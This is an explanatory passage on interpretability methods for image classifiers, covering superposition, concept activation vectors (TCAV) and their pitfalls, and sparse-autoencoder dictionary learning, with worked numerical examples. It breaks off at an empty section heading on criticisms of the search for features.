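A layer can have polysemantic neurons even when it has enough neurons to give each feature its own. In the toy network with mixed neurons, both neurons responded to both stripes and necks, but the directions for the two features were perpendicular, so rotating the axes would give each feature its own neuron again. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the directions of the features, which must overlap but still allow the features to be recovered, rather than by what the neurons respond to.

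If rotation is the cause, all the features can be separated by a set of perpendicular axes with at most one axis per neuron, which is impossible if there are more features than neurons. An experimenter who already knows the stripe direction could also test for interference by adding a giraffe to photographs of zebras. In the triangle, the giraffe halves the recovered stripes, while in a rotated layer it leaves them unchanged. The test would need controls, because the giraffe might cover part of the zebra, or an earlier giraffe neuron might have a negative weight to the stripe neurons. A complete rotation is unlikely in convolutional classifiers, because randomly rotating their neurons reduces both the match between separately trained networks and the number of neurons that fit named concepts. A partial rotation that mixes only a few neurons remains possible.

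Mixing can also arise by accident from the random weights that training starts with. According to *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025), Lecomte and colleagues showed that starting weights can produce polysemantic neurons even in a network with enough neurons for all its features. Such coincidences would be common. Suppose each of 512 features ends up on whichever of 2,048 neurons has the largest starting weight for it. There are 130,816 pairs of features, each with a 1 in 2,048 chance of sharing a neuron, so about 64 pairs would share one even though there are four neurons for every feature.

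*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) provides some evidence from small networks with 512 features. Adding neurons beyond 512 hardly improved performance and mostly increased the number of neurons with a single meaning. Among these larger networks, those whose biases started below zero ended up with more single-meaning neurons and performed better than those whose biases started at zero on average. When there were fewer neurons than features, the more polysemantic networks performed better.

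Researchers can test for accidents by training the same network from several random starts. A neuron for cats and cars that reappears each time is unlikely to be an accident. A neuron that doesn't reappear isn't necessarily an accident, because superposition can also combine different features in each run if several combinations work equally well. Elhage and colleagues expect some combinations to recur, since which features are combined depends partly on which occur together in the data.

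Widening the layer is another possible test. Superposition should decrease as the number of neurons approaches the number of features, while some accidental pairs should remain even when there are many more neurons than features. But in a real classifier, a wider layer may also learn more features. This may be one reason people found the neurons of larger image networks no easier to understand in the two-photograph tests.

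The remaining explanation is that the things are related and observers have missed what they have in common. For example, the neuron for stripes, fences and blinds may respond to parallel bars. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) identifies a similar problem in language models, where a neuron may seem to respond to several concepts because the texts use the same word in different senses. A neuron that responds to "bank" in texts about rivers and in texts about money might just be responding to the word.

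The way researchers count polysemantic neurons can also hide a property that the classes share. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* treats a neuron as polysemantic if it is among the most active 30 per cent for more than one class. In GPT-2, more than 60 per cent of the most active neurons were the same for positive and negative film reviews, the two classes of the IMDB dataset. Many of these shared neurons may respond to something that both kinds of review contain.

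*Zoom In* rejects this explanation for the neuron that responds to cats and cars. Images synthesised to activate it show eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things, with no subtle shared feature. This evidence is reasonable but not conclusive, because synthesised images can be misleading. A car's headlights and grille look somewhat like a face, which could connect car fronts with cats' faces, though not with cats' legs. An experimenter could check by showing the neuron other face-like objects, such as electrical sockets, and cars with their headlights covered. If the sockets have no effect and the covered cars still activate the neuron, the resemblance isn't the cause. The experimenter could also examine the incoming weights, since separate inputs from neurons that detect whiskers and neurons that detect metal would suggest separate meanings.

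Some features may also share space because they are related. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues distinguish this "structural" sharing from sharing that only saves space in *Spectral Superposition* (2026). Their example is the days of the week, which a network might store in a common plane because their order forms a circle. The ten curve detectors of Inception V1 suggest a visual counterpart, since orientations also form a circle. If a network stored orientation in this way, splitting it into independent features would lose the order of the orientations.

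### Measuring superposition in trained classifiers

In a real classifier, nobody has a list of the features to count. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimate the number instead. They first use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation pattern as a sum of a few learned directions. They then calculate each direction's share p of the total activity and combine the shares into an effective number of features:

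F = e^H, where H = −(sum of p × log p)

H is the entropy of the shares, which is highest when all the directions are used equally. F divided by the number of neurons is the number of effective features per neuron, and Bereska and colleagues count a value above 1 as superposition.

If stripes, necks and wheels share two neurons and each account for a third of the activity, F = 3, or 1.5 features per neuron. If stripes account for 80 per cent of the activity and the other two for 10 per cent each, F is about 1.9, or 0.95 per neuron. Because this is below 1, the measure no longer indicates superposition, even though the three directions overlap exactly as before. The measure estimates how heavily a layer uses its space, so a low value doesn't prove that every feature has its own neuron.

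The estimate correlated well (0.94) with the true answer in toy models where that answer is known. Bereska and colleagues then used it to test a prediction about image classifiers. Elhage and colleagues had found that as superposition formed, toy networks became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial examples, because small changes to many overlapping features can add up to a large error in one. If superposition is the main cause of this vulnerability, training a classifier to resist adversarial examples should reduce superposition.

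Bereska and colleagues tested this on several kinds of network, including convolutional ones and a ResNet-18, using pictures of handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10's ten classes. When the task was simple and the network had plenty of capacity, training it to resist adversarial examples could increase the number of effective features while making the network more robust. The number fell when the task was complex or capacity was limited. These results contradict the simple prediction, but superposition may still contribute to the weakness in some networks.

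They also found that dropout reduced measured superposition. But dropout can still produce polysemantic neurons, because it favors keeping copies of a feature in several neurons. The number of polysemantic neurons and the amount of superposition can therefore change in opposite directions, so a survey of polysemantic neurons, such as the one for CLIP, can't measure how much superposition a network has.

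All these measurements depend on the sparse autoencoder finding the features that the network uses. If it splits stripes into "near stripes" and "distant stripes", the count goes up although the classifier hasn't changed. The toy models can't show how serious this problem is for photographs, because their features are independent directions by design.

It is still partly an assumption that a trained classifier represents its features as directions and has more features than neurons. The word "feature" is itself hard to define without referring to neurons. Elhage and colleagues prefer to define a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and they admit that this is slightly circular. On their account, a real network is a noisy, compressed imitation of a much larger one in which stripes and necks would each have their own neuron.

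## Reading "striped" from many neurons at once

A layer may store stripes as a mixture of neurons, with no single stripe neuron. A researcher can look for this mixture by training a simple classifier to tell striped pictures from other pictures using the layer's activations. The classifier's weights form a *concept vector*, a direction in activation space that points towards "striped". *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) used concept vectors to measure how much a concept influences a class. The best-known example of this method, called "testing with concept activation vectors" (TCAV), is the effect of "striped" on the class "zebra".

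### From striped pictures to a score

The researcher first has to find the vector:

1. Collect pictures that show the concept, such as striped textures, and a second set of random pictures. Neither set has to come from the network's training data, and "striped" doesn't have to be one of its classes.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations in one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier on the activations. It looks for a list of weights v and a constant b such that v·a + b is positive when the activations a come from a striped picture and negative when they come from a random one.
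4. Take v as the concept vector and scale it to length one. The classifier separates the two sets with a flat boundary, and v is the boundary's normal, the direction perpendicular to it, pointing to the striped side.

Kim and colleagues treat each position in a convolutional channel's map as a separate number, so the vector can give the same channel different weights on the left and right of the picture.

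The next step is to see how the zebra score responds to this direction. For a zebra photograph x with activations a, the directional derivative is

S(x) = ∇h(a) · v

where h is the part of the network that computes the zebra score from the layer's activations. The gradient ∇h(a) is taken over the layer's activations instead of the pixels, so S(x) is how fast the score would rise if the activations moved towards "striped". The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive.

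Suppose a layer has two neurons and the classifier finds v = (0.8, 0.6). The table compares v with a random vector, (0.6, −0.8), using invented gradients for five zebra photographs.

| Zebra photograph | Gradient for neuron 1 | Gradient for neuron 2 | Derivative along v | Derivative along the random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.20 | 0.40 |
| B | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.5 | −1.0 | −0.20 | 1.10 |
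| D | −0.2 | 1.5 | 0.74 | −1.32 |
| E | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.14 | −0.02 |

For photograph A, a step of 0.1 along v adds 0.08 to the first neuron and 0.06 to the second, which raises the zebra score by about 0.22. Four of the five derivatives along v are positive, so the TCAV score for "striped" is 0.8. The TCAV score uses only the sign of each derivative, so photograph E, where the effect is tiny, counts as much as A.

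The random vector scores 0.6, and the vector pointing the opposite way would score 0.4. Random vectors are as likely to point one way as the other, so their average score is 0.5, but a single one can score far from that. For example, in the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50, the class score is a weighted sum of the activations, so the gradient is the same for every photograph and almost any vector scores exactly 0 or 1, whatever it stands for.

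Kim and colleagues therefore train the classifier typically 500 times, with a new set of random pictures each time. They use a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) compares the scores with those of vectors trained on random pictures alone.

A small effect can pass the test. If the scores from 500 runs had a standard deviation of 0.2, an average of 0.53 would pass easily. The runs also share the same striped pictures, so a peculiarity of those pictures would affect every run and could produce a passing result.

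### The effect of "striped" on "zebra"

Kim and colleagues applied the method to two ImageNet classifiers, Inception V1 and the later Inception V3, and compared "striped" with "dotted" and "zigzagged". They computed each texture's vector by training a separate classifier to tell that texture from the other two, instead of from random pictures. "Striped" was the most important of the three for zebras wherever the vectors passed the test. In one layer of Inception V1, "dotted" also had a high score, but the vectors there failed the test. *FastCAV* (2025), which proposes a faster way to compute concept vectors, again found that "striped" affected "zebra", with both the new vectors and the usual ones.

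This is good evidence that the zebra score is more sensitive to stripes than to dots or zigzags. The comparison doesn't include necks, legs or manes, so it can't show how much stripes matter compared with the rest of the animal.

Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV in an experiment where they could tell roughly what each network relied on. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word written on each picture, and varied how often the word matched the class. They then tested the networks on pictures without the words, where a network that had relied on the words would do badly. The networks had recognised cabs mainly from the picture, and cucumbers sometimes from the picture and sometimes from the word. The TCAV scores for "picture" and "word" closely matched these results. People who looked at heat maps of the most important pixels correctly identified whether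 the picture or the word was more important only 52 per cent of the time, about as often as by guessing.

### A combination against the best single neuron

A single neuron might detect stripes just as well as a concept vector does. *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) compared the two for 1,189 of the concepts in Broden, the dataset used in Network Dissection, mainly in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet.

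In one task, Fong and Vedaldi used the network's activations to outline the concept in a picture. They marked where each neuron's response was in its top 0.5 per cent, as in Network Dissection, and trained a weighted sum of these marks to match outlines that people had drawn. In the other task, they used a weighted sum of the neurons' average activations to predict whether the picture contained the concept. For both tasks, they chose the best single neuron on training pictures, then scored it and the weighted sum on new ones.

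In the last convolutional layer, the combination did at least as well as the best neuron for 75.7 per cent of concepts when outlining and 88.1 per cent when classifying. For some colors it did up to four times as well. Outlining scores generally rose by a factor of two to four in networks trained with human labels, and five to six in networks trained without them. When a single neuron did better, the concept usually had few training pictures or covered very little of each picture, so the combination's weights may just have been poorly trained.

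Part of the gain in outlining probably comes from the threshold. It limits a single neuron's score for common concepts, whereas a combination can add up the areas that many neurons mark. The threshold can't explain the results for classifying, which didn't use one.

Fong and Vedaldi then limited the combination to the neurons with the largest weights, to see how many of the layer's 256 neurons were needed. For outlining, the scores stopped improving at about 8 neurons for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colors. Classifying scenes took about 15 neurons, and classifying most other kinds of concept took up to 50. Broden has no outlines for textures, so "striped" appeared only in the classification task.

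They also counted how many concepts each neuron was the best match for. In the first layer, about 15 per cent of the neurons were the best match for at least 20 concepts when outlining and at least 30 when classifying. Some sharing is unavoidable there because the layer has few neurons, with an average of 10.7 concepts per neuron for outlining alone. In every layer, though, some neurons were the best match for many concepts and others for none. One neuron in the last layer responded to sheep, horses and cows, apparently because it detects the torsos of grazing animals.

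Single neurons are still relevant. For about 82 per cent of the concepts with outlines, last-layer neurons that matched the concept better on their own also tended to have larger weights in the combination. If a network has a neuron that responds mostly to stripes, that neuron is likely to have a large weight in the stripe vector, along with dozens of others.

The vector also depended on the task that Fong and Vedaldi used to find it. The vectors closest to "dog" were "cat" and "horse" when the task was outlining, but "muzzle" and "paw" when it was classifying.

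### Layers and positions

Nicolson and colleagues found that TCAV scores also depend on the layer. They trained "striped" vectors in several layers of a ResNet-50, and the linear classifiers were more than 96 per cent accurate in each. In one late layer, "striped" counted in favor of "tiger" and "leopard", but the scores from earlier layers suggested that these classes weren't sensitive to it. Leopards have spots, so the late vector may stand for patterned fur in general.

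Across 16 concepts and six classes, the concept counted for the class in half the layers and against it in the other half in only 2.1 per cent of cases. In 14 per cent, the concept counted in the same direction in no more than three-quarters of the layers.

Such disagreements can arise because the same change in one layer can affect the next layer differently for different pictures. Suppose a neuron in the next layer computes ReLU(a − 1). Adding 0.5 to a changes nothing for a picture where a is 0, but raises the output by 0.5 for a picture where a is 2. No single vector added in the later layer can reproduce both effects. Nicolson and colleagues proved that two vectors in different layers can be equivalent for all inputs only if the function between the layers has a special form, which they consider unlikely in a trained network. They recommend computing vectors for several layers instead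 of relying on one.

A vector can also encode "stripes on the left" instead of stripes. To show this, Nicolson and colleagues made Elements, a dataset of colored and textured shapes, and trained a network to recognize classes such as "striped triangles on the left". A vector trained on pictures with stripes on the left had a high TCAV score for that class, while one trained on pictures with stripes on the right often did no better than random vectors. For a ResNet-50, they grayed out parts of real striped pictures and found that the vector's weights were large mainly where the stripes remained.

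If all the striped examples show stripes in the middle, a researcher could therefore underestimate how much stripes elsewhere matter. Nicolson and colleagues suggest mapping the size of the vector's weights at each position to reveal this problem. Researchers can also use the vector's dependence on position to test whether a network treats stripes the same way wherever they are. If position shouldn't matter, they can add up each channel's map before training the classifier, so that every channel has a single weight.

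### What a vector labelled "striped" can include

A concept vector is named after the researcher's label for the pictures, but the classifier may use anything that sets those pictures apart. In one version of Elements, triangles were the only shapes that could be red. A network trained to find striped triangles got high TCAV scores for "striped" and "triangle", as it should, but also for "red". It almost certainly didn't need red, because it correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles. The vectors for "red" and "triangle" pointed in similar directions, so a step towards one was also a step towards the other. Nicolson and colleagues call such vectors entangled.

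The same problem arises with zebras, because a vector trained on mostly black-and-white examples may combine stripes with that coloring. A vector can also encode the absence of other concepts. In Elements, the vector for "red" pointed partly away from "blue" and "green", since a shape can have only one color. A "striped" vector trained against dotted and zigzagged pictures will likewise include "not dotted".

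Researchers can look for entanglement by calculating how much two vectors overlap (their cosine similarity). This helps only if they have a vector for the other concept.

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, show that the linear classifier's accuracy is weak evidence about this. They trained vectors for 148 kinds of object in a ResNet-50, using 50 pictures with each object and 50 without. For each object, they then collected pictures that the classifier had wrongly classified as containing it, such as scenes without a horse, and trained a second classifier with these as the positive examples. The second horse classifier could still pick out real horses fairly well, although its training set contained none. On average, the second classifiers were 74 per cent accurate, compared with 81 per cent for the originals, and their vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.62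 with the original vectors.

A vector for "horse" may therefore point largely towards pasture. To test this, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of the test pictures with random ones. They also compared other ways of finding the vector. One trains the vector to match outlines of the object drawn by people, and another subtracts the average activations for pictures without the concept from the average for pictures with it. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

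| How the vector was found | Ordinary pictures | New backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 82.9% | 55.1% |
| Linear classifier, one weight per channel | 84.8% | 57.1% |
| Difference of averages | 80.4% | 53.5% |
| Matching outlines, one weight per channel | 72.8% | 60.7% |

Pasted backgrounds look unnatural, which may account for some of the drop in accuracy. But the vectors trained on outlines lost much less accuracy than the others, so reliance on the background probably explains a large part of the drop. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested only objects, not textures such as "striped".

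Their vectors still partly captured the intended concept. A step towards "dog" raised the probability of dog breeds about 70 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for most other classes. In several late layers, however, dog breeds didn't stand out from other classes.

### Which pictures the researcher chooses

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2022), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues used two different collections of labelled pictures to train two sets of vectors for the same 32 concepts in the same scene classifier. Both sets detected their concepts well, but the two vectors for each concept were almost perpendicular on average, with a mean cosine similarity of about 0.08.

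Two very different vectors can both detect stripes if the network has duplicate neurons. In the toy network with two stripe neurons, a vector that uses only the first is perpendicular to one that uses only the second, and both detect stripes perfectly. In a real layer, the classifiers may also have learned different clues from the two collections. Dogs, for example, appear in 12 per cent of the pictures in one collection and 0.5 per cent in the other.

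Naming single neurons has the same problem. Ramaswamy and colleagues used Network Dissection to name 123 neurons with each of the two collections, and 60 got very different names. One was named "pool table" with the first collection and "horse" with the second. They recommend choosing example pictures that resemble the network's training data.

The result also depends on which random pictures are used. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, warn that the same concept and network may give a TCAV score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. They proved that, under mild conditions, the variance of the vector falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random pictures, and confirmed this for "striped" in a ResNet-50. But the variance of the TCAV score often stopped falling as N grew.

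The two-neuron example shows why. If another set of random pictures turned v by 11 degrees, from (0.8, 0.6) to about (0.9, 0.44), the derivative for photograph C would change from −0.20 to just above zero. The TCAV score would rise from 0.8 to 1, even though moving in the new direction would barely change that photograph's zebra score. If a class has many photographs with derivatives near zero, even a small change in the vector flips some of their signs.

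Wenkmann and Garreau therefore advise spreading a fixed number of random pictures over several runs and averaging the scores. For a stable vector, they recommend using as many random pictures as possible in one run and taking the difference of averages. *A High-Resolution Landscape Dataset for Concept-Based XAI* (2026), which examines networks that predict where species live, uses this kind of vector because it is less sensitive to noisy examples. But a stable vector can still be inaccurate, and the difference of averages did worst in the test with new backgrounds. If nearly every picture of a horse contains grass, adding more random pictures won't remove the grass from the average.

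### Whether the network uses the direction

A linear classifier can find stripes in activations that the network never uses, such as those of a stripe neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero. TCAV handles this case correctly because the directional derivative is zero. But the red triangles show that the derivative can be positive even when the network doesn't need the concept.

The derivative can also miss a concept that the network uses, because it measures the effect of a small change in the concept rather than of removing it. Let s be the evidence for stripes, from 0 to 1, and let the zebra score be s − ReLU(s − 0.5), which rises to 0.5 and then stays there. In a photograph of a clear zebra, s is 1, so a slight change in s has no effect on the score. The derivative is zero for every such photograph, so the TCAV score is 0, which would normally mean that stripes lower the zebra score.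 But removing the stripes would reduce it from 0.5 to 0.

Ramaswamy and colleagues give another reason to doubt that networks use the concepts in such explanations. They found that many concepts were harder to learn from a network's activations than the classes they were supposed to explain. In one experiment, the explanation for "bathroom" included "toilet", "shower" and "bathtub", all of which were harder to learn than "bathroom". A network is unlikely to recognise bathrooms mainly by first recognising concepts that are harder to learn. The researchers therefore recommend using only concepts that are easy to learn, though they add that this doesn't guarantee a correct explanation.

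The researcher also has to think of the concept before testing it. If a classifier recognises zebras partly by the way stripes narrow towards the legs, nobody will find out by testing "striped", "dotted" and "zigzagged". A longer list would cover more possibilities, but people have trouble using one. In experiments by Ramaswamy and colleagues, participants recognised 72 per cent of the relevant concepts in a picture when the explanation had 8 concepts, but 57 per cent when it had 32, and most wanted no more than 32. Even a long list can't include a property that has no name, which is one reason to look for directions without labelled examples.

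## Learning a new set of features from the activations

Dictionary learning looks for directions without labelled examples. It searches a layer's activations on many photographs for a list of directions, called the dictionary, so that each activation pattern can be rebuilt by adding up a few of them. People then name each direction by looking at the photographs that activate it most, as they do with neurons.

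### Codes and a dictionary

Let A be a table of activations with one row per photograph and one column per neuron. Dictionary learning approximates it as

A ≈ Z × D

Each row of D is a direction. Each row of Z holds one photograph's codes, which give the amount of each direction in that photograph. Most of a photograph's codes should be zero.

According to Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, several methods minimise the same error, the squared difference between A and Z × D, and differ only in the limits they put on Z and D. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows no negative numbers:

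minimise ‖A − Z × D‖² with Z ≥ 0 and D ≥ 0

The directions can then only add to each other, not cancel, which tends to produce many zeros. The method suits activations taken after a ReLU, because they are never negative either.

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that computes the codes. From an activation pattern x it calculates the codes f and a rebuilt pattern x':

f = ReLU(E·x + c)

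x' = b + f1·d1 + f2·d2 + …

Here d1, d2 and so on are the dictionary's directions, E is a grid of weights, and b and c are biases. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

‖x − x'‖² + λ·(f1 + f2 + …)

where λ sets how much the penalty on active codes counts. A common variant, TopK, has no such penalty and simply keeps the K largest codes.

Suppose a layer has two polysemantic neurons. Neuron 1 responds to stripes and wheels, and neuron 2 to long necks and wheels. Let the dictionary contain the directions (1, 0) for stripes, (0, 1) for necks and (0.6, 0.8) for wheels. With n1 and n2 as the activations, a sparse autoencoder could compute the codes

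stripes = ReLU(n1 − 0.75·n2)

neck = ReLU(n2 − (4/3)·n1)

wheels = ReLU(2.5·n1 + 2.5·n2 − 2.5)

| Photograph | n1 | n2 | Stripes | Neck | Wheels | Rebuilt activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1, 0 |
| Giraffe | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0, 1 |
| Truck | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.6, 0.8 |
| Zebra and giraffe | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.75, 2 |

Each of the first three photographs has a single active code, although the truck activates both neurons. Without a direction for wheels, the truck would need codes of 0.6 for stripes and 0.8 for necks. Its penalty would then be 1.4λ instead of λ, so training can reduce the penalty by learning the third direction.

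In the last row, the autoencoder wrongly represents a zebra beside a giraffe as something with very strong wheels, and it rebuilds the activations badly. If such photographs are rare, the error adds little to the average loss, and training may not correct it. Dictionary learning therefore depends, like superposition, on few features occurring together.

### Neurons and dictionary directions compared by people

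In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2024, revised March 2026), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues tested whether people find dictionary directions easier to understand than neurons. They recruited 481 participants for three experiments on ResNet50 and VGG16, two convolutional networks trained on ImageNet.

They chose 80 neurons from each network, spread over many layers, and paired each with a direction. To find each direction, they took the 300 images that activated the neuron most and used NMF to learn ten directions from the whole layer's activations on those images. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest. If a neuron responded to both cats and cars, this procedure might separate the two and keep the more common one.

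As in the earlier human tests of neurons, participants chose between two photographs, so guessing would be right half the time. They saw nine strong and nine weak examples, and each participant judged only neurons or only directions.

Colin and colleagues noticed that participants could often succeed by recognising the category, as when the strong examples all show zebras and the choice is between a zebra and a truck. So in the second and third experiments, the researchers chose weak examples with the same ImageNet labels as the strong ones, or with closely related labels when there weren't enough. The table shows the results for the 392 participants who completed the experiments and passed the attention checks.

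| Experiment | Neurons | Dictionary directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, no control for category | 78.8 ± 1.5% | 83.5 ± 1.4% |
| ResNet50, with the control | 76.2 ± 1.6% | 85.1 ± 1.4% |
| VGG16, with the control | 77.1 ± 1.6% | 81.5 ± 1.5% |

Participants did significantly better with the directions from dictionary learning than with the neurons in all three experiments. But they could already partly understand the neurons, with scores far above 50 per cent. If participants either knew the answer or guessed, a score of 76.2 per cent means they knew it about 52 per cent of the time, and 85.1 per cent means about 70 per cent.

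The advantage seemed larger in deep layers, where a classifier would have to combine stripes and necks into animals. Directions became clearer with depth in both networks, with correlations of 0.35 in ResNet50 and 0.38 in VGG16. For neurons the correlations were 0.09 and 0.24, and neither was significant after correction for multiple tests. The evidence is better for ResNet50, where the gap between directions and neurons is larger.

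A direction could be easy for people to understand but unimportant to the network. Colin and colleagues checked this by estimating how sensitive the class scores were to each neuron and direction. They found no significant difference between neurons and directions in ResNet50, while in VGG16 the directions mattered slightly more.

ResNet50 seemed easier to understand than VGG16 when participants judged directions, but not when they judged neurons. Its directions were also spread over more neurons, averaging 0.40 on a scale from 0 (a direction that uses all neurons equally) to 1 (a single neuron), compared with 0.45 in VGG16. Colin and colleagues interpret this as a sign of more superposition in ResNet50, although a layer whose features have only been rotated away from the neurons would also score lower.

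They inspected the trials and found that some could still be solved by category, so they acknowledge that their control for category worked only partly. They also learned each dictionary from one neuron's top images, whereas researchers normally use the full range of a layer's activations. Two networks are also too few to show what makes one network clearer than another.

### Automatic scores for clarity

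Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, had already found directions that seemed clearer than neurons, with clarity measured by computer instead of by human judges. They scored each direction by how visually similar its five top images were to one another, using a measure based on another network. The measure agreed reasonably well with people's answers in the early layers of a ResNet50 but less well in later ones, so they concentrated on an early layer of a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10.

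The best method tested was K-means, which sorts the activation patterns into groups and uses the center of each group as a direction. Its 256 directions scored higher on average than the layer's 256 neurons, and higher than directions from NMF or a sparse autoencoder. K-means may have an advantage on this score because it groups pictures with similar activations, and in an early layer those pictures probably look alike.

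Klindt and colleagues also added the activations of two neurons at a time. Most pairs were less clear than the clearer neuron alone, but some were clearer than either. Pairing helped least when a neuron was already clear. Mixing a clear stripe neuron with others will probably make it less clear, but a stripe feature shared by two unclear neurons may become visible only in their sum.

Klindt and colleagues applied the same analysis to recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys and found clearer directions there too. One dataset came from a study that had concluded that individual neurons encode separate, interpretable properties of faces. In the new analysis, groups of neurons matched such properties even better than individual neurons did.

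### The missing curve detectors

Sparse autoencoders can also find features that a search through single neurons would miss. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained them on five early layers of Inception V1, with two to eight times as many directions as neurons. OpenAI researchers had described this network's ten curve detectors as covering all orientations.

Gorton tested the network on drawings of curves at many orientations and sizes. Some of the learned directions responded almost exactly like the known curve neurons. Others responded to orientations in between, where no neuron responded, so the network represented those curves only by combinations of neurons.

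The autoencoder also split a neuron that responded to curves in two very different orientations. It found one direction for each curve and a third that still responded to both. To check whether the third was a mistake, Gorton trained two more autoencoders with larger penalties on active codes. As the penalty increased, the double-curve direction became weaker and the two single-curve directions became stronger. This suggests that the double-curve direction was left over from an incomplete separation. But it also shows that the list of features depends on the size of the penalty, λ, which the researcher chooses.

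Gorton calls the work a very early report and gives examples instead of a systematic count. In two layers, she trained the autoencoders on only one of the parallel branches into which Inception V1 divides its neurons, because she assumed that each feature would stay within a branch. Later experiments showed that many features were spread over several branches. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) continued this work and concluded that understanding the whole network would still require automated descriptions of its features.

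### Dictionaries that change from run to run

Training a sparse autoencoder twice on the same activations can produce two considerably different dictionaries of directions. Fel, Lubana and their co-workers measured this by pairing each direction from one run with a direction from another and averaging the cosine similarity of the pairs, which is 1 for identical dictionaries. They tested several networks, including DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on unlabeled photographs. In one case, the second most important direction for "rabbit" had a similarity of only 0.58 to its best match in the next run.

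The table gives results for DINOv2. Semi-NMF and convex NMF are versions of NMF that also work with negative activations.

| Method | Variation in the activations recovered | Similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|
| TopK sparse autoencoder | 89.5% | 0.54 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.93 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.93 |
| Relaxed archetypal autoencoder | 89.3% | 0.93 |

Their solution, the archetypal autoencoder in the last row, requires each direction to be a weighted average of real activation patterns, with positive weights that add up to one. If the only patterns were (1, 0) for a zebra and (0, 1) for a giraffe, it could learn (0.5, 0.5) but not (1, −1), which is far from the pattern any photograph produces. In practice, it averages 32,000 typical patterns, and the relaxed version allows small deviations from these averages.

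Fel and colleagues also tested whether the methods could recover features known in advance. They made collages of four objects, such as gems, and looked for the direction that best indicated whether each object was present. In a ResNet50, the best directions from an ordinary TopK autoencoder were right 81.5 per cent of the time, and those from the archetypal autoencoder were right about 96 per cent of the time.

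The restriction can make it impossible to isolate stripes. An average of real activation patterns includes whatever the photographs have in common, so if every striped animal in the collection were a zebra, no average could contain an animal's stripes without its mane. Two runs could then agree perfectly on a direction that mixes stripes with manes.

### Regions instead of directions

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, used an archetypal autoencoder to learn a dictionary of 32,000 directions from a 768-neuron layer of DINOv2. Only eight directions could be active for each patch of a photograph. They then trained a linear classifier on the activations to find which directions mattered for each ImageNet class.

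For several classes, including rabbit, fox and cat, one of the three most important directions was active everywhere except on the animal. It became inactive when the animal disappeared from the picture, so it wasn't a background detector. Fel and colleagues call these "Elsewhere" concepts. A heat map of such a direction on a zebra photograph would highlight the grass, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the classifier was relying on grassland.

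The dictionary also departed from the usual assumption that directions are sparse and nearly perpendicular. Many directions formed clusters, and some came in opposite pairs, such as one for white shirts and one for black shirts. Three directions were active across the whole dataset and encoded whether a patch was on the left, on the right or at the bottom.

Fel and colleagues therefore propose that concepts are regions of activation space. In their account, a patch's activations are a sum of several weighted averages, each taken over a different group of landmark patterns. An invented example with one group for animals and one for lighting is

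activation = (0.8·zebra + 0.2·horse) + (0.5·sun + 0.5·shade)

The weights in each bracket are positive and add up to one, so "zebra" is a landmark with a region around it. The weight for "zebra" can't exceed 1, whereas a patch could always move further along a direction and become more zebra-like. An experimenter who pushes the activations past the landmark produces a pattern that the network would never produce on its own.

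Part of the argument comes from how transformers work. An attention head, the component that moves information between patches, outputs a weighted average of this kind, and the network adds the outputs of several heads. The experimental evidence is weaker. Ten landmarks per image rebuilt the activations more accurately than the sparse autoencoder did, but the landmarks were specific to each image, whereas the autoencoder used one dictionary for all of them. Fel and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say that other arrangements could look the same.

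Even if the proposal is right, one layer's activations may not reveal the groups. Every number from 0 to 3 is the sum of a number from 0 to 1 and a number from 0 to 2, but also of two numbers from 0 to 1.5, and you can't tell from the total which pair of ranges produced it. Fel and colleagues prove that sums of regions have the same problem. They suggest using the attention weights and earlier layers to find out how the network built the sum.

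Convolutional classifiers have no attention heads, but their features may still take up more than one dimension. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, group the directions of a dictionary into blocks and look for codes z that minimise

½·‖x − z × D‖² + λ × (number of active blocks)

The penalty counts a block once, however many of its directions are active. For example, a block of two directions can store the orientation of a curve as a point on a circle, (cos θ, sin θ). An ordinary sparse autoencoder would need a series of separate directions around the circle to do the same.

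Fel and colleagues report that all the curve detectors in Inception V1 read from one continuous surface of this kind. If so, Gorton's missing detectors may be more points on that surface rather than additional features. In artificial data made from circles, spheres and similar shapes, the block methods recovered 93 to 97 per cent of the variation in each shape on average, compared with about 53 per cent for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. That test favors the block methods, because the data had the structure they assume. Zebra stripes also vary in width and orientation, so a network could store "striped" in a block rather than along a single direction.

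### Criticisms of the search for features

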